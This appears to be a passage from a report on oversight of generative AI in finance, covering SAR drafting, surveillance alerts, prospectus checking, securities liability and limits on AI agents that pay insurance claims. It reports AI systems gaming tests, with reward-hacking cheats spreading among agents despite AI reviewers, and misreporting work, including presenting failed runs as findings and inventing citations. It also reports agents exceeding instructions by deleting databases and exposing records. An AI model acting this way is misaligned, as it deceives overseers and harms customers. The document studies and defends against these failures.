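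The proposed system would split the work among several AI agents, including one that checks the draft, and investigators would review and revise the result. The checking agent may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the draft. The system would also hide sensitive customer details before sending anything to an outside model, which is a sensible precaution.

An invented detail in a SAR can do lasting harm because the customer isn't allowed to know the report exists, and so can't correct it. Police might treat a payment that never happened as evidence. Software should compare every name, date and amount in the draft with the bank's records, and block the draft if anything doesn't match. The investigator can then concentrate on whether the facts support the suspicion and whether the draft leaves out an innocent explanation, such as the bakery's festival.

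Before the system writes anything, the investigator should also decide whether to file a report, because a fluent draft can make a weak case look convincing. Otherwise, a bank might report every doubtful case to protect itself, since reports would be so easy to draft. FinCEN (2026) wants banks to give law enforcement the most useful information about the most serious threats, and many weak reports would make that information harder to find.

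### Staff messages and marketing

Banks and brokers monitor emails, chats and calls for signs that employees are leaking confidential information, manipulating markets or misleading customers. False alerts are a problem here too. The research firm 1LoD surveyed institutions for Shield, which sells software for monitoring communications. More than 90% of them still had surveillance systems that produced large numbers of alerts, and 52% called false positives a highly significant problem. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports no meaningful improvement since 2024, despite higher spending on AI.

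A language model can recognise that "this trade is going to kill me" is not a threat, which a list of forbidden words can't do. But it may miss slang or a private code that two traders have agreed on. The bank can test the model by planting test messages, and should have a person read the whole conversation before accusing an employee.

Marketing is easier to oversee than staff messages because there is far less of it. A person can approve each advertisement after AI has checked it for missing risk warnings or promises of guaranteed returns. The reviewer still has to judge the overall impression, since an advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

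FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Under those rules, firms must supervise their employees' communications, and a qualified supervisor must approve most advertising to the public before its release, even if AI has already checked it.

### Missed crime and wrongly closed accounts

If a bank misses a scam, the victim's money may be gone before anyone investigates. FinCEN linked cryptocurrency investment scams to about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity reported between September 2023 and December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks and brokers can also face large penalties. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful breaches of US anti-money-laundering law, its largest such penalty against a broker.

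These penalties give firms a strong reason to escalate doubtful cases, and much of the resulting harm falls on innocent customers. In the earlier example, 3,996 false alerts reach the analysts after triage. If the analysts wrongly escalate 2% of them, up to 80 innocent customers a month could face an investigation, a frozen payment or a closed account. A week without access to its account could leave the bakery unable to pay its staff or buy flour.

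A false alert can also make the next one more damaging. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses a customer's earlier alerts to help judge a new one. If the system counts those alerts without showing that analysts cleared them, an innocent customer can look more suspicious with each new alert. The bank should record why it cleared the bakery's festival takings and show that explanation when the same thing happens next year.

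Customers often don't learn why a bank has closed their account, partly because US law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). But banks may legally say more than many customers are told. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the federal bank regulators in September, explains that a bank may discuss the transactions behind its concerns, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that suspected fraud could be the reason for a restriction or closure.

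The statement doesn't require these conversations, but banks should usually have them before closing an account, unless a warning could help a criminal move the money. Asking the baker one question about the festival might settle the matter. A person who has seen the evidence should approve every closure, and the bank should count how many accounts it later restores. That number will understate the mistakes, since many customers will go to another bank.

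### What US and European rules expect

Until April 2026, US banks had a separate 2021 interagency statement on managing the risks of anti-money-laundering models. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, their general guidance on models. On the same day, the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) withdrew that agency's earlier letters on the subject.

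SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules and generative AI. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores the bakery's deposits, but not a simple rule that flags large cash sums or a language model that closes the alert. A bank should still test all three together, because a mistake in any of them can harm a customer.

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, encourages banks to use machine learning and generative AI responsibly, and says that firms won't face a greater risk of enforcement solely for using them. FinCEN also worries that guidance on model risk may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" for this work. It published that criticism a week before SR 26-2 came out, so it was responding to the older guidance.

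Once a bank had set up a proper AML programme, the proposal would limit major enforcement action to significant or systemic failures in running it. The limit is reasonable, since no bank can catch every suspicious transaction, and it could make banks more willing to close low-risk alerts. But it would not protect a bank that ignores warnings from its own tests. If a test with seeded cases finds that AI triage is closing true alerts, the bank should be able to show what it changed. The testers would also have to be independent, which generally rules out the AML officer and anyone who reports to that officer.

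These rules are not final. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October. According to the FDIC (2026), FinCEN also proposed changes to the checks banks make on their customers on 17 November, and the comment period runs into 2027.

The EU is firmer about human involvement. Its new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets firms use AI in customer checks. But decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely the firm checks them, must have "meaningful human intervention", Huyut notes. Customers will also be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

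The requirement covers accepting customers as well as refusing them, so a bank that lets AI clear a sanctions alert and then opens the account automatically may break it. Having an analyst approve hundreds of cleared alerts with one click probably wouldn't satisfy it either. Banks that plan to automate these checks have until July 2027 to decide which cases a person will examine and to test whether that person catches the AI's errors.

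## Drafting financial documents

Most documents that banks and insurers write go to people who rely on them when they lend, invest or pay. A prospectus offers shares or bonds to investors, and an earnings report shows how a company did in the latest quarter. A research note gives an analyst's view of what an investment is worth. Regulatory filings show supervisors, for example, how much capital a firm holds. A credit memo or a client letter may have only one reader. Generative AI can draft all of these, but its drafts look finished even when they contain errors, so the firm needs a reliable way to find the errors before anyone signs.

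### How a draft is made

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to sell shares in New York, and its bank uses AI to draft the prospectus. Someone first gathers sources such as accounts, contracts and board minutes. The AI extracts figures from them, calculates growth rates and margins, and writes the text. People then check the draft, and the company's officers and directors sign the filing.

A mistake in an early step can carry through all the later ones. The chain's audited revenue rose 16.1%, from $41.5 million to $48.2 million. But the folder also contains an older, unaudited version of the accounts, which shows revenue of $49.6 million. If the system uses that version, it will calculate growth of 19.5%. The arithmetic will be correct and the sentence will read well, but the growth figure will be wrong, and it may also appear in the summary and two charts. Someone should therefore approve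 the list of sources before drafting starts and remove any outdated versions.

### Types of error and the checks that catch them

Checkers need to know what they are looking for, because a check that catches one type of error can miss another completely.

| Error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | A market study that doesn't exist | Open the source and find the passage |
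| Wrong figure | Revenue from the accounts before the audit | Compare with the approved source and recalculate |
| Wrong period or unit | Nine months' profit presented as a full year's | Read the column heading and footnotes as well as the number |
| Missing risk | No mention that one supermarket buys 40% of the bread | Compare the draft with a list of risks made from the sources |
| Misleading emphasis | Sales growth on page 1, the loss on page 90 | Have an expert read the whole document as an investor would |

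Reviewers can catch some wrong figures without checking a source, because the document contradicts itself. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, describes an example in a report on loyalty schemes by the Canadian arm of the accounting firm EY. The report's summary put the worldwide market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. Software can list every figure for the same quantity and flag the ones that disagree.

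Missing material is harder to find because there is no sentence to check. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a law firm's site, lists missing required financial footnotes among common AI errors in US filings. It also warns that a model may confuse the rules on how a company will use the money it raises with those on its recent sales of unregistered shares. A reviewer could verify every sentence in such a draft and still approve a filing that breaks the rules.

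A draft can also mislead even when every fact in it is true. AI tools often assemble a company's risk section from other companies' filings, which produces sensible general warnings such as "we could lose a major customer". That warning is misleading if the company lost its largest customer last month. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because its filings had presented a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already materialised. Someone who knows what has happened at the company recently is best placed to catch this.

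### The arithmetic of a long draft

Suppose a draft contains 400 factual statements and each has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Such drafts would contain four errors on average. The table shows how much those odds improve with checking.

| Share of errors that checkers catch | Errors left on average | Chance of an error-free draft |
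|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Real errors are often not independent, since one outdated spreadsheet can make ten statements wrong at once. If errors always came in groups of ten, an average of four per draft would mean that about two drafts in three had none and the rest had ten or more. A firm that checks only a few drafts could easily find them all clean and miss the errors in the others. But one correction to the spreadsheet would fix all ten errors, so checkers who find an error should ask what caused it and look for others with the same cause.

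Most errors are minor. But even if only one in ten could affect a reader's decision, an unchecked draft would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one such error.

Cutting a draft from 400 statements to 200 raises its chance of being error-free from 1.8% to 13%. AI makes it easy to add pages, so a firm should set a length limit before drafting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wants shorter disclosures, partly because of the work they require. Its chief economist, Joshua White, said of disclosures that "you have to verify it, you have to stand behind what it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*.

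### Checking statement by statement

Before a share offering, securities lawyers often compile a back-up file that ties each factual claim in the prospectus to a supporting document. Firms can do the same for AI drafts, and software makes the process much cheaper.

Financial drafts can use the source links recommended earlier for medical summaries, but each link should lead to the exact page or spreadsheet cell and record the version of the document. If the system has no source for a statement, it should leave a visible gap. The checker has to confirm that the source supports the whole statement, including the date, the unit and any qualification. For example, if a supermarket's contract to buy bread is "subject to annual review", it doesn't support the claim that the seller has "secured" the customer.

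Ordinary software should recalculate every figure from the approved sources, which is a much stronger test than asking the language model to confirm its own arithmetic. The recalculation has to cover the inputs as well as the formulas, because the models in the Excel tests described earlier got far more formulas right than numbers.

A different person should check for omissions, starting before they read the draft. That person uses the accounts, contracts and minutes to list what an investor would need to know, adds everything the filing rules require, and then looks for each item in the draft. Someone who reads the draft first will tend to focus on the risks it mentions.

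Documents change until the last day, so the firm should record every change to a checked statement, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it. It should then recheck that statement and every other one that uses the same figure. If the auditors revise the chain's revenue on the final evening, its growth rate and profit margin change too.

Finally, before work begins, the firm should name the person who will sign the document. That person should receive the list of unresolved questions with the draft and have the authority to delay publication. For the small bakery's £60,000 loan, the signer is the credit officer. A share offering has many signers, so each needs to know which parts they personally have to investigate.

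The full procedure would be excessive for 10,000 routine client letters. It is usually safer to fill a fixed, approved template with figures from the firm's database and use generative AI only for letters that need individual explanation, which a person can then read. For an internal research note, the firm might check every figure but only a sample of the background statements.

### How much AI can draft now

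In January 2025, Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, told a conference that AI could complete 95% of an S-1 in minutes. An S-1 is the form, including a prospectus, that a company files with the SEC to go public. According to Confino (2025), in *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*, the same work used to take six people two weeks. Confino does not give an error rate or define the 95%. Goldman declined to comment.

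The claim may well be true by word count, since much of a prospectus is standard language that changes little from one company to the next. Solomon acknowledged that "the last 5% now matters", and that part probably includes the company's particular risks and the judgements about what to emphasise. Alan Denenberg, a lawyer who works on share offerings, responded within days that AI was a good starting point "but not much beyond that", according to Davis Polk's *Alan Denenberg discusses with The Information why IPOs still need humans*. Law firms earn fees for writing these documents, so Denenberg had a financial interest too.

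Goldman doesn't appear to have published a test since then. The Stack reports that a Wells Fargo analyst was still pressing Solomon about Goldman's AI-driven operating model on an earnings call a year later. Models have improved a great deal since the original claim, so newer tests by others are a better guide.

One of the most useful tests comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gave models its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

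One mistake GPT-6 Astra made would be dangerous in a research note. It ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Because the 22% figure matched the data, a checker could have found the problem only by asking why so many runs had failed.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models struggled to pick out the key findings, which is also the hard part of drafting an earnings report. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm shouldn't let a model be the only judge of its own draft.

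Epoch tested only a few tasks, none of them in finance, and set the standard itself. Its ranking may also not carry over to a bank. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance. Still, Epoch's results match what a bank should expect from a good AI draft, which is useful material that needs an expert editor. Some smaller jobs no longer need one. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

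Long source files may make drafts worse. *Context Rot*, a study by Kelly Hong, examined how models' performance degrades as their inputs grow longer, according to Epoch AI's staff profile of Hong. A bank could therefore give the model only the documents relevant to each section of a prospectus, then have someone check that the sections are consistent.

### When a model guesses

A model that lacks a fact can leave a gap or make something up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. The researchers' employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model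 guesses when it doesn't know.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a draft needed 20 facts that were in neither the sources nor the model's training, GPT-6.2 Astra would invent about 12 of them at these rates, and Gemini 4 Argon about one. Any facts the model left out would be easy to notice, but the invented ones would look like the rest of the draft's facts.

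The test measures what models remember, but a drafting system should be working from documents, so these rates are not the share of statements that would be wrong in a prospectus. A low rate alone isn't enough to recommend a model. Artificial Analysis reports that before it revised its questions in October, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score for correct answers, at 67%. A bank should run its own version of the test by removing a few necessary documents from the folder and counting how often the system leaves a gap.

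Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2 and thinks its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", though he still finds important areas where it falls well behind people (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). If he is right about the errors, checkers will find fewer invented citations and should spend more of their time on omissions and emphasis. But the guessing rates suggest it is too early to stop opening the sources.

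### Reports that went out with errors

The best-documented failure is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's employment department, which paid A$440,000 for it and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, drew attention to its errors, according to Newsday (2025). The errors included references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to a partial refund.

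Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version of Deloitte's report deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte said the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but readers can't easily check it. If Deloitte had linked each finding to its evidence, it could have shown which findings relied on the false references and what else supported them.

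Willison (2025) points out that the new version at least includes a note giving the dates of both versions and explaining that Deloitte corrected the citations. A bank that corrects a published research note should also list each change and send the list to everyone who received the original, because some clients may already have traded on it.

Similar cases followed at the other large accounting firms. EY Canada withdrew its loyalty report in May 2026 after GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that most of the report's citations were false. In June, GPTZero reported that only five of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents accurately matched real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that KPMG also made false claims about how the Swiss bank UBS and several public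 bodies use AI, which all of them disputed. KPMG took the report down while it reviewed how its staff had produced it, according to International Accounting Bulletin. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says that GPTZero has since found false footnotes in four reports from PwC Middle East.

GPTZero sells software that detects AI writing, so it benefits from the publicity, but the Financial Times verified its findings on KPMG and PwC. The cause of the errors is less certain. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed how much KPMG used AI. This hardly matters for a firm's own checks, because a false citation needs correcting whether a person or AI wrote it, and opening the cited source will reveal it more reliably than an AI detector will.

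All these documents were consulting or marketing reports, not audits or securities filings. The nearest case in a formal filing is an emergency motion by the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI-generated errors in it (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm had strong reasons to check its work and the expertise to do so, so a deadline may be enough to make a manual check fail.

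There seems to be no confirmed public case yet of a company having to correct a US securities filing because of an AI drafting error. This may be because securities filings usually get more scrutiny than marketing reports, but outsiders are also less likely to find the errors. Anyone can check whether a cited academic paper exists, but only the bakery chain and its advisers can see that a revenue figure came from the wrong version of the accounts.

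### Who is liable for a US filing

Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, had a material error when it took effect. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors can also sue if the statement left out a material fact that the rules required it to disclose, or without which its other statements were misleading.

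The company is liable even if it was careful and the mistake was innocent. Investors can also sue everyone who signed, every director, the underwriters (here, the banks that sell the shares) and, for the parts they certified, experts such as auditors. The signers must include the company's chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers, and a majority of the board.

The directors, officers and underwriters have a due diligence defence, which the company lacks. For most of the document, they must show that, after a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, that the statements were true. The standard of reasonableness is the care that a prudent person would take with their own property. For the parts that an outside expert certified, such as the audited accounts, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to believe, and did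 not believe, that the statements were false.

Courts expect an "investigation" to include verifying what others say. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court rejected the defence of underwriters who had asked management sensible questions but had not checked the answers against contracts and other records. It also rejected the defence of a director who had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on colleagues' assurances.

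Reading a fluent AI draft and finding it plausible looks even weaker than what those underwriters did. Directors also cannot treat the AI system as an expert, because the law reserves that role for people whose profession gives their statements authority and who consent to be named. A record of who compared each statement with its source, and what they changed, would be much better evidence of an investigation. This is a reading of the existing rules, as courts have not settled how these tests apply to AI-written filings.

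Suppose the chain sells five million shares at $20, an error comes to light, and the price has fallen to $14 when investors sue. Damages could reach $30 million, minus any part of the loss that the defendants can show had another cause.

The chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify, for every quarterly and annual report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses, which would include controls on drafting with AI. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful.

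Investors who sue over such reports usually rely on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and have to prove intent or recklessness. An honest mistake that a careful check missed doesn't meet either standard. Officers would be in a worse position if their own tests had shown that the drafting system produces false figures and they published its work unchecked.

In the US, an analyst must certify that a research note accurately reflects their personal views of the company. An analyst who lets AI write the recommendation and adopts it without reading the evidence will find it hard to certify that truthfully.

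### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Whether an AI draft saves time depends largely on how long it takes to find the source of each statement. Suppose a credit officer needs six hours to write a memo on a small bakery by hand, and the memo contains 60 factual statements. AI produces a draft in minutes, but without links to sources. If the officer takes five minutes to find and check each fact, checking takes five hours. Reading the accounts for omissions takes another hour, and corrections take half an hour. The total is 6.5 hours, half an hour more than writing the memo by hand.

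With working links, each fact might take one minute to check, and the total would fall to 2.5 hours, a saving of more than half. A firm that compares only the drafting times would see a very large gain in both cases. It should measure the time from receiving the documents to signing, and add the hours spent on corrections after publication.

If six people take two weeks to draft a prospectus, they spend about 480 hours on it. If an AI draft contained 3,000 statements and each took three minutes to check, checking would take 150 hours, so the AI would save many hours even if the draft needed a lot of rewriting. But lawyers and bankers already check human drafts, and they would still have to investigate the company if AI wrote every word, so the total cost of going public would fall by much less than the cost of drafting.

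Writing the memo without AI also has a benefit that these sums leave out. An officer who builds it from the accounts may notice that the bakery's flour costs have doubled, but may never look at that line when clicking through 60 links to confirm the facts in an AI draft. The hour spent reading the accounts without the draft is therefore the last one a firm should cut, even when managers are disappointed by how little time the AI has saved.

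## AI agents that take actions

When an AI agent changes a customer's record, sends a letter or makes a payment, any mistake takes effect before anyone checks it, whereas a wrong figure in a draft does no harm until someone relies on it. The firm therefore has to limit what the agent can do and prepare to undo its mistakes.

### How errors build up

Suppose an agent settles an insurance claim in ten steps, such as finding the policy, reading the photographs and calculating the payment. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An insurer that handles 200 such claims a day would make at least one mistake in about 19 of them. To get 99% of claims entirely right, it would need each step to be right 99.9% of the time.

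An agent may do better than this if it corrects some of its own mistakes. But one early mistake, such as attaching a claim to the wrong policy, can cause others. A simple check at the start that the name, address and policy number match would prevent this.

Longer tasks give errors more time to spread. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run for hours, but said that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

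### The growth in tools that act

An agent can only do what its tools allow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study was part of a collaboration between the Bank of England and the UK AI Security Institute, the government research body where Stein works. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Small programs called MCP servers each offer one or more tools.

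Stein separated tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The growth in payment servers was in line with that of public tools overall, which grew slightly faster, about 36-fold over roughly the same period. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool for real work, and the study doesn't cover the private tools that banks build. Software development and other IT work made up 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service made up 5%. The study shows that tools for connecting agents to payment services are easy to find, but not that banks are letting agents move money.

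A tool that only sends payments is fairly easy to limit, but one that controls a web browser is much harder, because it lets the agent do almost anything the logged-in user can. General-purpose tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. A bank or insurer should give its agents narrow tools wherever it can, even if a browser would be quicker to set up.

In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of organisations deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

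### Limits on what an agent can do

The FSB's final report warns that increasingly autonomous systems could take unauthorised actions or disrupt connected systems, according to DIGIT. Developers have reported agents exceeding their instructions, so a firm shouldn't rely on instructions alone. An agent may ignore a £500 payment limit in its prompt, but a payment system that rejects larger sums will block the payment.

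Each agent needs its own login that no employee or other agent shares. Otherwise, the firm can't tell who changed a record, and it can't block one agent without blocking everyone who uses the same login. If an agent passes work to other agents, each of those needs its own login too.

The firm should then give that identity only the permissions the job requires, which security specialists call least privilege. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's draft recommended this for agents, along with access that can change in real time. For example, a claims agent could gain access to a customer's file when it receives the claim and lose access when the claim closes. Stein cites cases of deployed agents deleting databases and exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent without permission to delete or share records could not have done this.

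Permissions should also cover the agent's memory, which may carry information from one customer's claim into the next. Someone could plant false information there to influence later decisions. Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, told the NAIC working group that insurers need to know what information an agent keeps, for how long, and whether they can correct or delete it when a policyholder asks.

A list of forbidden actions is meant to prevent harm an agent could do with permissions it legitimately has. An agent might need to update bank details for one customer and pay another, but it should never change a customer's bank details and then pay that same customer without a person's approval. The list should also forbid the agent from switching off its logging or giving itself more access. The firm should enforce the list in software, send an alert whenever an agent attempts a forbidden action,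 and test the list by trying each action from the agent's login.

The firm has to repeat these tests when it changes anything around the model. Imsirovic described tests by the AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better at multi-step cyberattacks when testers gave them ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. A claims agent that gets more time, more attempts or another tool may likewise be able to do things it couldn't do when the insurer approved it.

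### Approvals

A sum of money is the simplest measure for the risk-based triggers that the FSB wants. The limit should apply to the whole claim, because an agent with a £500 limit per payment could settle a £1,350 claim in three payments of £450.

Money is a poor measure of some risks. A letter cancelling a family's home insurance costs almost nothing to send but could leave them without cover for a fire. Imsirovic therefore argued that the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up a policy is very different from changing it. A firm could let an agent read freely within a claim and make changes that are easy to reverse, but require it to ask for approval before doing anything else.

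Approvers need to see the evidence and the exact action they are approving, including the amount and the receiving account. If the agent later changes the amount or the account, the software should cancel the approval.

For larger payments, the firm can require dual authorisation, where two people must approve. The FSB's draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, especially for customers' money, according to The Asian Banker. The two people should check different things, such as whether the policy covers the claim and whether the account belongs to the policyholder. A second agent should not count as the second person, since both agents might accept the same forged invoice.

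### Logs, stopping and reversal

An agent's log should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what happened. It needs to record what the agent read, each tool it used and what the tool returned, the contents of any record before and after the agent changed it, and who approved what. The versions of the model, the prompt and the tools should be in the log too. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agent's own explanation of a decision is useful but not enough, because a language model's written reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. A firm can test its logs by picking ten finished cases at random and asking an employee from another team to reconstruct them.

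Switching off an agent may not stop payments and letters it has already queued. A kill switch should therefore withdraw the agent's access, freeze its queue and stop any other agents it has given work to. It should also list unfinished cases, because an agent that stops halfway through a claim may have marked it as paid without paying it.

The log should contain the old value of any record the agent changes, so that the firm can reverse the change. Payments and letters are harder to reverse, so a short delay before they go out helps. For example, if an insurer releases the agent's payments once a day, at 5 p.m., employees can cancel a mistake from that morning before any money leaves. A person should first approve any action that even a delay wouldn't make reversible.

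### An agent that settles small property claims

Suppose a home insurer uses an agent for small claims, such as broken fences and stolen bicycles. The agent handles 200 claims a day and pays £250 on average, after deducting a £100 excess (the part of each loss the customer bears). The table shows one reasonable set of limits.

| Task | What the agent may do alone | When it must ask a person |
|---|---|---|
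| Read | The claim, photographs, policy and repair prices | It needs another customer's file |
| Decide | Accept that the policy covers the loss, and set the amount | The evidence conflicts, the fraud score is high, or it would refuse or reduce the claim |
| Pay | Up to £500 a claim, to the account that pays the premiums | The sum is larger, the account is new, or the customer has already claimed this year |
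| Write | Send approved templates that confirm receipt or payment | Any other letter |
| Change records | Update the progress of the claim | It would change the policy, address or bank details |

A storm breaks a customer's fence, and the repair will cost £420. The agent confirms that the policy covers storm damage, checks the photographs and the weather on that date, deducts the excess and requests a payment of £320. The payment system checks the limits itself. It also caps the agent's total payments at £60,000 a day, which is £10,000 more than the agent pays on a normal day. If a fault made the agent pay £500 on every claim, the cap would stop it after 120 claims. After a big storm, a manager could raise the cap for the day.

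Suppose the photographs show a neighbour's fence, and the insurer finds out a week after paying. If the customer lied, the insurer can try to recover the money on the grounds of fraud. If the customer uploaded the wrong picture by mistake and the insurer's AI agent missed it, the insurer should ask for the right one before it asks for any money back. It may decide that recovering £320 isn't worth the cost. Either way, it should correct the claims record, since a wrong entry could raise the customer's premium at renewal.

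Wrong denials are harder to find. This agent can't refuse a claim, but it can underpay one without detecting the reduction. Suppose that on Monday a vendor updates the pricing tool to deduct the excess automatically, but the agent still deducts it too. The customer with the broken fence gets £220 instead of £320. By Wednesday evening, the insurer has underpaid 600 customers by a total of £60,000.

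Neither the £500 limit nor the daily cap would catch this fault, because both only block payments that are too large. An alarm for unusually small payments would catch it on the first day, when the average drops from £250 to £150. The insurer should then stop the agent, use the logs to find every claim priced with the new version, and pay each of the 600 customers the missing £100 without waiting for them to complain.

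A person may also wrongly refuse a claim that the agent referred. To undo that, the insurer has to reopen the claim, pay it and compensate the customer for any costs the delay caused. It must also remove any fraud marker that the refusal created, including from databases it shares with other insurers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many firms will want several agents to share a job, with one checking another's work. Experiments on programming tasks suggest that this can go wrong even when the checker does its job well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. Agents were told not to write code that gamed the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.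 An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs and see whether an automated check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents who saw a cheating program that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read each program before it went into the record. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Although almost every cheat carried a "rejected" label, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. A firm that measured only the reviewer's detection rate, which was over 99%, would have thought the control was working. The reviewer and the agents used the same model, so a model can recognise a violation in another agent's work and still commit it.

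Correcting the record afterwards had a limited effect. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more for warnings from honest agents. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, in which case 39% cheated.

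These rates don't predict how often claims agents would cheat, because all the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are a safe choice in general.

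Still, an insurer could easily create similar conditions. Suppose its software accepts any storm claim with a weather report attached, and one agent attaches a report for the wrong date. If other agents can see that the claim went through, they may do the same. The insurer can reduce this risk by starting a fresh session for each claim and by marking work as accepted only after checks that the agents can't see. It should also keep rejected work out of any record that other agents read. Vaid didn't test that last measure, but it takes little effort. And the insurer should test its agents together, because agents that behave well alone may not do so in a team.

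### Using AI to monitor AI

Firms will use AI to monitor agents because people can't keep up with them. If a property-claims agent handles 200 small claims a day and takes 40 steps on each, such as searches and calculations, it takes 8,000 steps a day. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need about 67 hours. That is longer than the 50 hours adjusters would need to settle all 200 claims by hand, at 15 minutes each.

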